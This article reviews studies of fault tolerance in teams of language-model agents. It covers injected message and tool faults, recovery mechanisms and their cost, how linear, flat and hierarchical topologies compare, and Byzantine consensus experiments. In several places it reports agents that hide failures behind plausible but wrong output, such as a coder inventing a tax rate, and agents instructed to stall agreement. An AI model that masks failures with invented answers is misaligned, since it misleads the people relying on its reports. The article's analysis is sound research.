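Incomplete messages account for 69.6% of all silent failures. Of the failures after incomplete messages, 76.2% were silent, compared with 10.0% after outdated evidence and 2.3% after a lost request.

About 12,700 of the 15,882 faults (80.2%) led to failures, but the overall silent share of 20.7% is based on 8,335 of those failures. Roughly a third of all the failures lack the records needed to classify them, and Zhou and colleagues exclude these instead of guessing. If records are missing more often for some faults than for others, the true overall share could be higher or lower.

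### Why duplicated messages did so little harm in MAS-FIRE

MAS-FIRE also includes communication faults, and they barely mattered. Jia and colleagues injected three:

- **Message cycle:** a message goes back to the agent that sent it, which could trap agents in a loop.
- **Message storm:** the same message arrives many times.
- **Broadcast amplification:** a message also reaches agents that have nothing to do with it.

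MetaGPT's robustness score stayed above 93% with all three. It was the only system tested, because the other two have no separate component for passing messages. The few lost tasks may be chance failures, since MetaGPT with DeepSeek-V3 solved only 89% of its tasks even without a fault.

MetaGPT's program recognizes these faults by fixed rules. It drops messages it has already delivered, detects loops, and gives each agent only messages from the roles it subscribes to. Jia and colleagues report that these rules caught and repaired every injected communication fault. The experiment therefore confirms that MetaGPT's filters work, but gives little evidence of what agents would do without them.

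Zhou and colleagues' results suggest that the filters were essential. In a later experiment on protection, their unprotected teams failed every task in which a message arrived twice, presumably because an agent then repeated an action. With a rule to suppress duplicates, the teams solved all of these tasks.

The larger difference between the two frameworks is how their faults affect information. A duplicated, looped or misdirected message adds something unwanted, but the original content still exists. A program can remove the surplus by comparing message numbers, senders and recipients, without interpreting the text. However, if the entry about negative quantities disappears from the coder's list, a program set to expect three entries can detect that one is missing but can't work out the missing entry from the other two.

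A system can recover missing content only from another copy or the original source. Jia and colleagues found that when critical information went missing, MetaGPT's robustness score stayed above 90%, while Camel's fell to about 67%. They attribute the difference to MetaGPT's shared message pool, which Camel lacks. The pool stores all messages, so a later agent can look up what it is missing.

### Two protection mechanisms and their limits

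Zhou and colleagues tested two kinds of protection in 1,098 runs. Execution protection makes sure that each intended action happens once, by sending lost messages again and suppressing duplicates. Evidence protection works in three steps:

1. A program checks whether the evidence contains what the task requires and whether its parts are consistent.
2. If the evidence fails the check, the program rejects it and requests a fresh observation, without repeating the action itself.
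3. The deciding agent uses the new observation.

For the invoice team, the program would detect that the coder's list has only two of the three required entries and would rerun the missing trial without having the coder write the function again.

| Fault | Success without protection | Success with both mechanisms | Which one helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost message | 0% | 100% | Execution protection |
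| Duplicated message | 0% | 100% | Execution protection |
| Incomplete evidence | 55.6% | 100% | Evidence protection |
| Evidence with a corrupted identity | 50.0% | 100% | Evidence protection |
| Outdated evidence | 100% | 100% | Neither was needed |

The unprotected teams failed 106 times. Execution protection alone rescued 67.9% of these runs and evidence protection alone rescued the other 32.1%, with no overlap. A developer who adds only the usual retries therefore would not rescue the second group. However, the percentages are consistent with only 36 runs per fault, and the teams could do the tasks well. In a separate test on forum tasks, evidence protection raised success with incomplete evidence from 44.4% to 77.8%. That was also the rate without any fault, since protection can undo a fault's damage but can't make a hard task easier.

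The experiment also found errors that success rates don't measure. In one test, the unprotected flat team completed every faulty run, but in 97.2% of these runs an agent along the way had accepted wrong evidence. The runs still succeeded because there was a second copy of the evidence. Protection eliminated the wrong acceptances but left the success rate unchanged, so a test that measured only the final results would have shown no benefit.

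#### When evidence recovery fails

A fresh observation helps only if it arrives undamaged. To find the limit, Zhou and colleagues let the same corruption reach more and more of the team's messages. Each entry gives the number of successful runs out of 18:

| What the fault reaches | One path, unprotected | One path, protected | Two paths, unprotected | Two paths, protected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
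| First handoff only | 0 | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| First handoff and all later replacements | 0 | 0 | 18 | 18 |
| Every path for evidence | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

One backup path protects the team until the fault damages that path too. A second backup path can then protect the team, but only as long as the fault doesn't reach it as well. Resending corrupt evidence doesn't help, because the copy contains the same mistake.

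Anyone claiming that the protection "recovers from corrupted evidence" therefore has to state how many paths the corruption may affect and what information the check has. Zhou and colleagues' program has a specification of the evidence each task needs, but many office or research tasks have no such specification.

Protection added fairly little overhead. Requesting a fresh observation only after a failed check, instead of every time, saved two web requests per fault-free run (15.4% of requests in the linear team and 13.3% in the flat one) without changing success or the number of model calls.

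### Tools that fail for one agent

Agents also depend on tools, but the best-known tests of tool failure don't cover teams of agents. Gupta's ReliabilityBench measures an agent's consistency over *k* repeated runs, its robustness when instructions are reworded (with intensity ε), and its fault tolerance when tools are made to fail (with intensity λ). It combines these in a function, *R*(*k*, ε, λ), which gives the probability that the agent succeeds in all *k* runs at those intensities.

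For example, a user might ask an agent to book the cheapest flight from London to Paris for Bob. In one run the request is worded differently, and in another the flight search times out. After each run, a program checks whether the booking system shows a confirmed seat for Bob on the right flight. This makes the scoring reliable, because it doesn't depend on how the agent describes its work.

The experiments cover only a small part of this function. Gupta used 20 tasks, two runs per setting and three levels of rewording. The tests had either no tool faults or a single level of them, at which about 15% to 20% of calls fail. Both models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, are now old. With Gemini, the rate of success in both runs fell from 96.9% under ideal conditions to 84.0% when tool faults were combined with the strongest rewording.

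Gupta concludes that rate limits, which make a service refuse requests when they come too fast, are the most harmful fault. The evidence for this is thin:

| Fault | Success rate | Successful runs out of 80 |
|---|---|---|
| Timeouts | 98.75% | 79 |
| Partial responses | 97.5% | 78 |
| Mixture of faults | 96.25% | 77 |
| Rate limits | 93.75% | 75 |

The results for rate limits and for the mixture of faults differ by only two runs. The comparison of two agent designs has the same weakness. ReAct, which alternates between reasoning and acting, recovered from 38 of 47 faults, and Reflexion, which adds self-criticism after failures, recovered from 35 of 52. Self-criticism may well interfere with a simple retry, but with so few faults the difference could easily be chance.

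#### Taking the faults from bug reports

*Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* bases its faults and their frequencies on what developers report, whereas Gupta chose them by hand. MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a common standard for connecting agents to tools. The researchers collected 57,240 discussions of bugs and code changes from 1,774 public projects that offer tools through MCP, and had a language model identify those that described a failure. They then sorted the failures by type and by whether they were permanent, brief, or intermittent.

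Their program, MCP-Injector, sits between agent and tool and draws its faults from this distribution. Permanent failures with an explicit error message account for 9,075 of the 13,824 usable reports, so the program chooses this kind about 66% of the time. Explicit errors of any duration make up 71.2% of the distribution, wrong or malformed results 19.1%, and late or missing responses 9.7%.

The bug reports determine the mixture of faults but don't show how often tools fail. A project with 200 bug reports may have handled a million calls without trouble, and developers rarely report a problem that vanishes before they can reproduce it. The researchers acknowledge this and call the mixture a stress profile. The faults actually injected were even more one-sided than that profile. Of the 1,905 faults that MCP-Injector caused, only 9 were not permanent, partly because of how the program schedules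 faults that come and go. The experiment therefore can't show how well agents handle brief outages, the faults that retries are meant for.

The experiment has 1,350 runs: 25 tasks, two models, three frameworks for building agents, three random seeds and three conditions. The agent uses its tools directly in the first condition, through MCP-Injector with everything passed on unchanged in the second, and through MCP-Injector with faults injected in the third. The average task completion score fell from 8.08 out of 10 in the second condition to 3.23 in the third, but agents still finished 88% to 97% of the runs. They mostly delivered a worse answer instead of stopping, and in a team the next agent would have received that answer.

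In 55 of the 450 runs that were meant to include faults, no fault occurred, often because the agent called no tool. Excluding these runs increases the drop from 60% to 67%. One agent did a set of unit conversions from memory and scored 9.8 for fulfilling the task but 1.2 for its use of tools. Relying on memory may be harmless when converting miles to kilometers, but a coder agent that can't reach the tax service and writes down a remembered rate has created a new fault.

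#### Does a larger model help?

The paper's subtitle is "Scale Does Not Purchase Fault Tolerance". Its two models, gpt-oss-20B and gpt-oss-120B, are from the same family, and one is six times the size of the other. The researchers compared what share of its fault-free score each model kept when tools failed. The estimated difference between the models was −0.009 (95% confidence interval −0.39 to 0.37).

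This interval is too wide to support the subtitle. It is consistent with no difference and with a large advantage for either model, and the text of the paper reports only no detectable benefit. The two models also scored almost the same without faults (8.37 and 8.13 on completed runs), so the larger one had little extra capability that could have made it more fault tolerant. The larger model also encountered slightly more faults, 4.6 per run against 3.9.

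The frameworks differed more, but so did their exposure to faults. Agents in one framework met an average of 8.6 faults per run, compared with 2.3 and 1.8 in the other two. An agent that calls its tools more often gives the injector more chances to insert faults, so the ranking reflects both how well a framework handles faults and how many it encounters.

### Faults in the model's own replies

An agent also depends on the service that runs its model. AgentChaos simulates failures of that service by altering its replies before they reach the agent, without changing the agent's code. Its developers tested 65 fault configurations on five agent systems with four models. According to the project page, the share of tasks solved at the first attempt fell by up to about 50 percentage points.

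Some less drastic faults did more harm than the most drastic ones. According to the summary of findings for AgentChaos (2026), truncated and empty replies spread silently, and observers diagnosed truncation correctly in only 4.3% of cases. Zhou and colleagues found the same with incomplete messages, and the models in AgentChaosBench diagnosed explicit errors far more often than altered data. The three experiments inject faults at different places, which makes it more likely that faults generally go unnoticed when they leave readable text instead of stopping the program.

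Every agent in a team gets its replies this way, so the method works for teams as well as single agents. It matters whether the experimenter alters the replies to one agent or to all of them. If all the agents use the same company's model, an outage affects the planner, the coder and the tester together, so none of them can step in for another.

### From one agent to a team

ReliabilityBench and MCP-Injector have been used only on single agents, so their results describe one component of a team. The MCP-Injector paper states that its frameworks exclude multi-agent work. If each of the three invoice agents faces one tool fault and copes with it 90% of the time, independently of the others, all three succeed in 73% of runs (0.9³). The team could do better if the tester catches the coder's bad result, or worse if all three agents use the same broken tool.

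Predicting how a team will perform requires knowing what an agent does when it can't recover. Suppose the tax service is down, and one coder reports that it has no tax rate while another invents one. Both fail the task when tested alone and get the same score. In a team, the first coder gives the planner a chance to find another source, but the second passes on a silent fault. A test of single agents could easily record this difference by counting reported failures separately from those the agent conceals with a plausible answer.

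### Scoring recovery and what it costs

A success rate also doesn't show how much work a recovery took. Suresh Babu and Agrawal (2026) measure both success and the work of recovery in *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems*. Their orchestrator, the program that decides which tool or model an agent calls next, tries to identify the kind of fault and picks a repair to match. It retries after a timeout, corrects a malformed request, and looks for newer information if the old is out of date. It has a limited number of attempts.

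They measure four things:

- **Task success:** tasks completed correctly ÷ all tasks.
- **Recovery success:** detected failures that the orchestrator repairs ÷ all detected failures.
- **Silent failure:** wrong results without a warning ÷ all completed results.
- **Cost:** the number of calls to tools, to the model and to a verifier that checks results.

Zhou and colleagues' 20.7% is the share of *failures* that were silent. The same 1,722 cases make up 15.6% of all faulty runs with complete records. Neither figure can be compared with a share of completed results.

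In the main benchmark, 100 simulated tasks with increasingly frequent faults, the results were:

| Strategy | Tasks solved | Calls per task |
|---|---|---|
| No recovery | 70.1% | 1.61 |
| Retry the failed call | 94.5% | 2.24 |
| Start again with a new plan | 93.8% | 3.63 |
| Identify the fault and choose a repair | 98.8% | 3.25 |

The published recovery rates, only 24.0% for retrying and 27.6% for the self-healing orchestrator, are hard to reconcile with these results. They appear to be percentages of all runs rather than of detected failures. If every failed run in this benchmark involved a detected fault, the recovery rates as defined above would be about 81% for retrying (24.0 out of 29.5) and 96% for the orchestrator (27.6 out of 28.8).

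The call counts show how many extra calls each additional success takes, which success rates alone do not. For every 100 tasks, retrying takes 63 more calls than no recovery and solves 24 more tasks, or fewer than three calls per extra success. The self-healing orchestrator takes another 101 calls beyond retrying and solves about four more tasks, or about 23 calls per extra success. Whether those additional calls are worthwhile depends on how serious a failure would be.

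Most of the extra calls go to the verifier, which isn't always useful. When faults produced an error signal, the orchestrator solved 99.3% of tasks with or without the verifier. When tools returned wrong but plausible results, it failed silently 17.6% of the time without the verifier and never with it. Suresh Babu and Agrawal also compared strategies given the same number of attempts. The orchestrator solved 94.0% of tasks with a single attempt and retrying solved 85.3%, but the gap was less than one percentage point with five attempts.

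These numbers are more useful as an illustration of the method than as a prediction of performance. The main benchmark uses simulated tools and no live model, and its verifier catches every wrong result, which is unlikely outside a simulation. The strategies may also have faced different faults, because the random seed for each fault depended on both the strategy and the task. In a small test with a live model, all three strategies solved every task.

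The study also covers only a single orchestrator. For a team, the overhead would have to include the messages between agents and any work that the others must redo. Some calls also have more serious effects than others. Suresh Babu and Agrawal recommend more caution with tools whose effects are irreversible, such as purchases. If the invoice team resends a payment request because the first confirmation got lost, the customer may pay twice, but the call count rises by only one.

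## Why do the studies disagree about which team structure is most robust?

A developer can often change who sends messages to whom without changing the model, so it would be useful to know which topology copes best with faults. Four groups of researchers have compared topologies, and each got a different answer:

| Researchers | What the team had to cope with | Best result | Worst result |
|---|---|---|---|
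| Huang and colleagues | An agent that makes mistakes | Hierarchical: score fell by 5.5 points | Linear: score fell by 23.7 points (flat: 10.5) |
| Zhou and colleagues | A missing, late or defective message | Flat: 53.0% of runs succeeded | Hierarchical: 3.2% (linear: 3.3%) |
| Jia and colleagues | A faulty plan | Loop with a critic (Table-Critic): robustness score above 89% | MetaGPT: as low as 44% |
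| Mazumder and colleagues | An identifier to pass on word for word | Fully connected: tracer durability of 100% | Converging branches: 21% to 82% |

These numbers are on different scales, so only the rankings of the team structures can be compared. The clearest conflict is between Huang and colleagues (the group that made agents faulty, not the one behind UnCoBench), who found that hierarchical teams did best, and Zhou and colleagues, who found that flat teams did far better than hierarchical ones.

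Huang and colleagues found the same order of robustness with both of their models and both of their methods for making an agent faulty. But they tested the same six systems each time, two for each topology, so the consistent differences could be due to the systems' prompts or tools as well as their topology. The size of the drop in the hierarchical systems' scores is also uncertain. The paper's conclusion gives 12.1% and 9.2% for the two methods, about twice the 5.5 points in its results, perhaps because these are percentages of the original score.

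### The same names for different teams

The studies disagree partly because they use the label "hierarchical" for different structures. One of the two hierarchical systems that Huang and colleagues tested is MAD, in which two debaters answer the same question and a judge decides between them. In the hierarchical team of Zhou and colleagues, a supervisor gives the task to a single worker and so has only one answer to check.

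The flat teams differ just as much. Camel, which Huang and colleagues call flat, consists of two agents that take turns. The flat team of Zhou and colleagues is a chain of four agents with one extra link, which carries the worker's evidence directly to the agent that decides. Jia and colleagues also tested Camel but call it linear. They describe MetaGPT's organization as hierarchical and its order of work as linear, while Huang and colleagues call MetaGPT linear without making that distinction.

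The two studies therefore don't contradict each other about any particular arrangement of agents. Their opposite rankings of hierarchical and flat teams can both be true of the teams they tested.

The number of agents doesn't explain the ranking in Huang and colleagues' study. One faulty agent makes up half of Camel but only a fifth of MetaGPT, yet linear systems such as MetaGPT lost the most performance.

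### Where the fault strikes

Zhou and colleagues removed messages at three points in a run, which shows how much a ranking can depend on the point. These are the success rates for website administration tasks that the teams solved without a fault, with DeepSeek V4 Flash as the model:

| Lost message | Linear | Hierarchical | Flat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request to an agent or tool | 90.7% | 94.6% | 87.0% |
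| Observation from a tool or website | 72.2% | 62.5% | 75.9% |
| Evidence handoff | 0% | 0% | 94.4% |

Across all five kinds of task, the flat team's success rate was 66.5 percentage points higher than the linear team's when the evidence handoff was lost. At the other two points of failure, the difference was at most 0.7 percentage points. The flat team's extra link gives the worker a second way to send evidence, so it doesn't help if the request never reaches the worker and there is no evidence to send.

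The main experiment placed five of its six faults at the evidence handoff, and the overall success rate of 53.0% reflects that choice. If lost messages occurred equally often at each of the three places tested, the flat team's lead over the linear team would average about 22 percentage points. That lead would still be large, but it would come entirely from one of the three places.

The choice of faulty agent matters for the same reason. In their comparison of topologies, Huang and colleagues corrupted one of MAD's debaters and left the judge intact. They also corrupted agents that give instructions. Camel's programming score was 25.3 when the agent giving instructions was faulty and 29.3 when the agent following them was faulty. MetaGPT scored 22.0 with a faulty product manager and 26.8 with a faulty coder. They conclude that faults higher in the hierarchy do more damage, though these differences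 are only seven or eight programs out of 164.

The blind-trust test by Jia and colleagues provides stronger evidence. When they corrupted Table-Critic's judge, the system's robustness score with GPT-5 fell to 6%. A team that relies on a judge can cope well with a faulty worker but still do badly when the judge is faulty, and a test that corrupts only workers would not reveal that weakness.

### Tasks, models and instructions

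Jia and colleagues conclude that closed loops are more robust than linear workflows, but they ran each system on a different task. The gap of about 45 points between Table-Critic and MetaGPT under planning faults could therefore come from the team structure, the task or both. A bad plan may do more harm to a program than to an answer about a table.

Huang and colleagues' results show that the task can affect robustness as much as the team structure does. Faulty agents lowered programming scores by about 18 points more than translation scores, which is as large as the difference between their linear and hierarchical teams.

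Their own averages may contain some of this effect. Four of their systems did all four tasks, but Self-collaboration (linear) and SPP (flat) did only programming. Programming therefore makes up two of the five system-task combinations for linear and flat teams each, but two of eight for hierarchical teams. If every combination had equal weight, the difference in task mix alone would give the hierarchical teams an advantage of about 2.4 points. That would be about half of their lead over the flat teams, but only a small part of their lead over the linear ones.

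Differences between backbone models explain much less of the disagreement. Zhou and colleagues compared 1,408 faults that occurred in the same tasks at the same points with every model and topology. Changing the model fixed at most 4.5% of the failures, while switching to the flat topology fixed 19.3% to 27.0%. The two changes fixed almost entirely different runs. Mazumder and colleagues likewise found that all four of their models did worst with converging branches.

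The agents' instructions may matter more than the model. Huang and colleagues added Challenger instructions to Self-collaboration, one of the linear systems, and it recovered most of its lost score without any change to the links between agents. Much of the apparent weakness of a linear topology may therefore come from the agents' roles not including raising objections.

### Does the deciding agent have a second source?

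Huang and colleagues attribute the success of hierarchical teams to the top agent seeing several versions of the answer from agents working on the same subtask, and to a clear chain of command that prevents indecision. Experiments by Zhou and colleagues suggest that a clear chain of command is not enough on its own. Their supervisor was clearly in charge but depended on one worker and one route for its evidence, and its team did no better than the linear one.

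The other explanation fits more of the results. Its general form is that a team can survive a fault if the deciding agent has a second source of the same information that the fault has not reached. Zhou and colleagues explain their flat team's success this way, but applying the explanation to all four studies is an inference from the four studies' combined results. The best support comes from comparisons within one system, because the task and topology stay the same.

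In Jia and colleagues' MetaGPT results, the shared message pool protected the team well when an agent lost critical information, but much less when the plan itself was unworkable. The pool still worked, but it contained the bad plan. When the fault was an invented fact, a model could check it against the original task, which was still intact.

Self-collaboration shows the same pattern. Its compiler protected the team from syntactic errors but not semantic ones, because it independently checks whether the code runs, not whether it does the right thing.

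In both cases, the same team was robust to one fault and fragile to another, which labeling the team "robust" or "fragile" based on its topology would hide.

#### When the second source doesn't help

A second copy of the evidence is not always enough for a team to succeed when the evidence handoff goes missing. In the study by Zhou and colleagues, the flat team still had an intact copy for every kind of task. Its success rate was at least 92.7% with every model on administration and forum tasks, but across models it ranged from 42.9% to 100% on office tasks and from 0% to 53.3% on shopping tasks.

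The copy also helped less when the first message was altered than when it was missing. The flat team led the linear team by 42.3 points when the message was altered and by 66.5 when it was missing. In software repair, the flat team succeeded in 78.9% to 100% of runs without the handoff but failed every time the handoff was incomplete, even though the deciding agent received the complete evidence by the other route. The scoring may have contributed, since some tasks count as failed if the verifier accepts incomplete evidence.

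Classical theory suggests why missing and wrong messages differ. One surviving copy is enough if messages can only go missing, because any copy that arrives is correct. If copies can also be wrong, an agent that receives two conflicting ones can detect the error but can't resolve it by a vote, so it needs a third copy or some independent way to check.

In runs with complete records, the extra link reduced the failure rate from 94.6% in the linear team to 32.1% in the flat team, but the share of runs that failed silently barely changed, from 17.6% to 16.6%. Silent failures therefore made up more than half of the flat team's failures, and nearly all of them followed altered or incomplete content.

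### When a second input crowds out the first

The results of Mazumder and colleagues seem to contradict the idea that more sources help. These are the average scores for tracer durability, their measure of how deep into a team a planted identifier travels:

| Topology | GPT-4.1 mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Qwen-3.5-35B-A3B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 76% | 84% | 97% | 48% |
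| Branching tree | 77% | 76% | 91% | 49% |
| Converging branches | 49% | 64% | 82% | 21% |
| Fully connected | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The perfect scores for fully connected teams are weak evidence of how well the agents handle information. Every agent has a direct link to every other, so the identifier has few chances to get lost between agents. Mazumder and colleagues give the same explanation.

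Where branches converge, one agent has to combine messages from several others. In one task, one of three messages required the team to keep raw data for 97 days and to disguise personal data. The combining agent's plan covered the data pipeline, the hosting and the processor load, but left out both requirements.

The identifier didn't reach the end in 90 of the runs with converging branches, and losses like this account for 47 of them. In another 22, it was missing before the branches met, nearly always because the first agent had never mentioned it. In the remaining 21, a later agent dropped it. Individual links also lost the identifier more often than links in linear teams did. With GPT-4.1 mini, for example, they lost it in 33% of cases, compared with 16% in linear teams.

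These results don't refute the explanation based on a second source, because the other messages did not contain the same information. The requirement to keep data for 97 days came from only one source, and the two other messages competed with it for space in the plan. In the flat team of Zhou and colleagues, the extra link carried another copy of the same evidence. A diagram of who talks to whom doesn't show this difference, because both cases have two arrows into the deciding agent.

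The combining agents may be dropping whatever only one branch mentions, whether true or false. Teams with converging branches also had the lowest average rate of adopting a planted false statement with all four models. With GPT-4.1 mini, the rate was 7%, compared with 19% in linear teams. The pattern is weak, because topology had a statistically significant effect on adopting false statements only for Llama. If the pattern holds, dropping what only one branch mentions protects a team from one agent's false statement but also makes it ignore an important rule that only one agent has.

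Mazumder and colleagues designed each task for one topology, so teams with converging branches worked on different tasks from linear teams. They balanced the sets by subject and difficulty, but the tasks with converging branches may still contain more competing material. Their estimate that topology explains 7% to 40% of the variation in tracer durability may therefore partly reflect differences between the tasks.

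### An experiment that could decide

To find out how topology affects robustness, researchers need to give the same agents the same tasks and faults, and change only the links between the agents. Zhou and colleagues come close by comparing a linear team with a flat team that has the same four agents and one more link. When the handoff went missing, adding that link fixed 584 failed runs and caused no new failures. Their hierarchical team is less comparable, because a supervisor replaces three of the four agents.

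A fuller experiment would separate the shape of the team from the information that reaches the deciding agent. The invoice team could have a planner, a coder, a tester and an agent that decides whether to release the function. Researchers would arrange these four in a linear, a flat and a hierarchical topology, and build each in three versions:

- **No extra link:** the deciding agent depends on the normal route.
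- **An independent copy:** an extra link brings it the user's request and the coder's evidence directly.
- **An unrelated message:** an extra link brings it a text of the same length that contains none of the needed information.

The unrelated message would show whether an extra input is harmful by itself, as the results with converging branches suggest. Each of the nine teams would run with missing, incomplete and wrong messages at three points, and also without faults. With 100 tasks and five runs per task in each condition, this makes 45,000 runs, about 1.5 times as many as Zhou and colleagues did.

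If robustness depends on having a second source of information, the three topologies should do about equally well within each version, and the teams with an independent copy should do best when a fault affects the normal route. If hierarchical teams still did better than linear ones with the same information, the chain of command would be worth reconsidering as an explanation.

A team with more links has more places where a fault can occur. A linear team of four has three one-way links, while a fully connected team of four has twelve. Injecting exactly one fault per run does not account for this difference. Researchers could add runs in which every message has the same small chance of a fault.

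Mazumder and colleagues object to moving a task from one topology to another, because developers choose a topology to suit the work and a poor match could look like a lack of robustness. The fault-free runs would reveal such a mismatch. If a team does badly on a task without faults, researchers can exclude that task for all nine teams. The result would then apply only to work that suits several topologies, such as writing the invoice function. A developer whose task clearly calls for one topology would still have to test it separately.

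## Can language-model agents agree when some of them are Byzantine?

A team whose sources of information conflict still has to settle on one answer, which distributed computing calls the consensus problem. Without signatures, tolerating *f* Byzantine processes requires at least 3*f* + 1 in total. The results of two studies of language-model agents seem to conflict on whether this limit matters. *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that teams of seven agents keep answering correctly with six malicious members, when the classical limit for seven is two. *Can AI Agents Agree?* (Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer, 2026) finds that agents often fail to settle on a number even when all of them are honest.

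### Six malicious agents out of seven

Zheng and colleagues gave their teams ten school mathematics problems from GSM8K and ten questions from XSTest, which tests whether models refuse harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to kill someone in a video game. They linked the seven agents in a chain, a tree, a star, a layered network, a random network and a complete network, in which every agent has a link to every other. They used three measures:

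- **Initial agent accuracy:** the average share of agents with the right answer before they exchange messages.
- **Final agent accuracy:** the same share afterwards.
- **Round-level accuracy:** the share of questions that the network as a whole answers correctly.

With six malicious agents, the networks answered 70% to 90% of the mathematics problems and 10% to 90% of the XSTest questions correctly, depending on the topology. A single question changes a score by ten percentage points, so small differences between topologies mean little.

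The six malicious agents ran on GPT-3.5 Turbo and the honest agent ran on GPT-4o mini. All seven had the same instructions to be a helpful assistant, so none was trying to do harm. Zheng and colleagues picked questions on which the weaker model tends to do worse, but it was still right too often to represent a malicious agent. If all six malicious agents had always been wrong, initial accuracy could not have exceeded one in seven, or 14%. On the mathematics problems it was 63% to 71%, so the malicious agents must have given the right answer more than half the time.

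For comparison, the study includes "traditional agents", which give fixed answers that are always wrong if the agent is malicious. Networks of seven such agents tolerated two or three malicious ones. That is about the limit for a majority vote, which fails once four of the seven are wrong.

### How one agent can outvote six

Zheng and colleagues then designed a method called CP-WBFT, which gives more weight to confident agents. It has three steps:

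1. Each agent answers the question and receives a confidence score between 0 and 1.
2. Each agent compares its score with its neighbors' scores and adopts the answer of a more confident neighbor.
3. An aggregator chooses the answer whose supporters have the highest average confidence. The number of supporters only breaks ties.

One of their problems is to find the price of 12 concert tickets at $40 each, with 5% off every ticket beyond the tenth. The answer is 10 × 40 + 2 × 38 = $476. Suppose the honest agent answers 476 with confidence 0.95, while the other six take 5% off all the tickets and answer 456 with confidence 0.70. The method chooses 476, although only one agent started with it.

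The simpler way to get the scores is to have agents state their own confidence. The other is to have a classifier compute them from the numbers the model produces internally while writing its answer. Zheng and colleagues trained this classifier on answers labeled right or wrong, so it is in effect an answer checker, and it judged about 85% of new mathematics answers correctly.

With the classifier, every network answered all its questions correctly. These tests used Llama 3.1 for the honest agent and the older Llama 3 for the other six. Initial accuracy was one in seven, which is consistent with the honest agent always being right and the others always being wrong. The method therefore found the one right answer each time, but it was tested on only ten questions per task.

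Stated confidence was less reliable. In a complete network with six malicious agents, the team answered 30% of the XSTest questions correctly when it used stated confidence scores, compared with 80% in the earlier experiment without confidence scores.

In the star network with a malicious agent at its center, round-level accuracy with the classifier was 100%, but final agent accuracy was 29%, or two agents out of seven. The honest agent evidently persuaded the center, while the other five kept their wrong answers. The team's official answer was therefore right even though most of its members disagreed with it. This method works only if the aggregator is honest, whereas classical consensus does not assume that any component is immune to failure.

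### Agreeing on an arbitrary number

Berdoz and colleagues gave their agents a task with no right answer:

1. Each honest agent starts with a random number from 0 to 50.
2. In every round, each agent proposes a number with a reason, and all the others receive both.
3. Each agent votes to stop or to continue.
4. The run ends when two-thirds of all agents, including the Byzantine ones, vote to stop, or after 50 rounds.

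The agents have no reason to prefer one number to another. A run ends in valid consensus if all honest agents hold the same number and at least one of them started with it. If the vote ends the run when this condition isn't met, the consensus is invalid. If time runs out, there is no consensus. The study scores safety and liveness separately, which few tests of agent teams do.

The first 600 runs had no Byzantine agents:

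| Runs | Valid consensus |
|---|---|
| All | 41.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 15.8% |
| Qwen3-14B | 67.4% |
| Teams of 4, both models | 46.6% |
| Teams of 16, both models | 33.3% |
| Qwen3-14B, with a warning about Byzantine agents | 59.1% |
| Qwen3-14B, without the warning | 75.4% |

In AgentsNet, by contrast, several models solved nearly every consensus task, but the agents had no starting values and only had to give the same answer, 0 or 1.

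A program could solve Berdoz and colleagues' task in a single round by having every agent adopt the smallest number proposed. The agents' instructions don't include this rule, only to look at what most others propose and choose a number that helps. When all the numbers differ, there is no majority to follow, so each agent has to invent a tie-breaking rule that matches the others'. The low success rates show that these two small models, both from 2025, are bad at this, but not how a larger model would do.

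The gap of 16 percentage points may also overstate the effect of the warning, because the agents that weren't warned were reassured instead. Berdoz and colleagues describe the second set of instructions as free of any reference to Byzantine agents, but the published wording states that there are none and tells the agents to trust each other.

### Why the runs stalled

Berdoz and colleagues then added one to four Byzantine agents to eight honest ones running on Qwen3-14B. Valid consensus became rarer. Nearly all the failed runs timed out, and the honest agents seldom settled on an invalid number.

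This doesn't mean that the honest agents would resist an attacker who wanted a particular number. The Byzantine agents were instructed to prevent agreement and told that they won if time ran out, so their attack targeted liveness and mostly damaged that.

The voting rule made their job easier. The Byzantine agents' instructions call a vote to continue "usually best". If they all follow this advice, the honest agents have to supply every vote for stopping:

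| Byzantine agents | All agents | Votes needed to stop | Honest agents that can hold out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 6 | 2 |
| 2 | 10 | 7 | 1 |
| 3 | 11 | 8 | 0 |
| 4 | 12 | 8 | 0 |

With three or four Byzantine agents, a single honest agent that keeps voting to continue stalls the run, even if all eight honest agents already hold the same number. In the published results, such a run counts as a failure to agree, just like one in which the honest agents' numbers never converged.

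Some honest agents had good reason to hold out, because their instructions conflict. One part says that to win, "ALL agents must propose the SAME value". Another says that only the honest agents must match, and the voting instructions add that Byzantine agents may never agree. An agent that follows the first statement waits for agreement from Byzantine agents that don't intend to agree.

The condition for valid consensus is also stricter than the classical one, which only requires that if all honest agents start with the same value, they keep it. Suppose eight honest agents start with eight different numbers, and a Byzantine agent behaves exactly like an honest agent that started with a ninth. The honest agents can't tell which agent is Byzantine, so no fixed protocol can guarantee that they won't agree on its number. Since invalid consensus was rare, this problem explains few of the failures,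 but even a perfect protocol would sometimes fail the test.

In another respect, the test is mild, because a Byzantine agent has to send the same message to everyone. All agents therefore see the same list of proposals, and if they all apply the same fixed rule to it, such as taking the middle number, they agree after one round, however many of the proposals are lies. In a real network, the designers would have to enforce this consistency. *Certifiable Semantic Agreement Among LLM Agents* (2026) does so with reliable broadcast, a protocol that ensures honest agents never accept conflicting messages from the same sender.

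Finally, each configuration with Byzantine agents had only 25 runs. Even if all 25 time out, the 95% Wilson confidence interval for the success rate extends to about 13%.

### Right answers and shared answers

The two studies don't contradict each other, because agents can check their answers in only one of them. Any agent that can do the arithmetic can work out the price of 12 concert tickets by itself, so if six others give a different price, it can check its work and keep its answer. But no calculation favors 17 over 31, so an agent that starts with the number 17 can succeed only by doing what the others do.

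The classical bound concerns the second kind of problem and gives the minimum number of processes needed to guarantee that the honest ones decide alike. In a team with six Byzantine members and one honest one, this agreement is automatic, because the honest agent can keep its own value and has no other honest agent to match. So the results of Zheng and colleagues don't refute the bound, and the case with six malicious agents doesn't test it.

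The final accuracy also counts the malicious agents' answers. In the complete network with the classifier, it reached 100%, so all six malicious agents had replaced their wrong answers with correct ones. Classical theory does not require faulty processes to cooperate, because they can't be relied on to do so. A team can use a less demanding protocol to tolerate an agent that makes mistakes but follows the rules and accepts correction.

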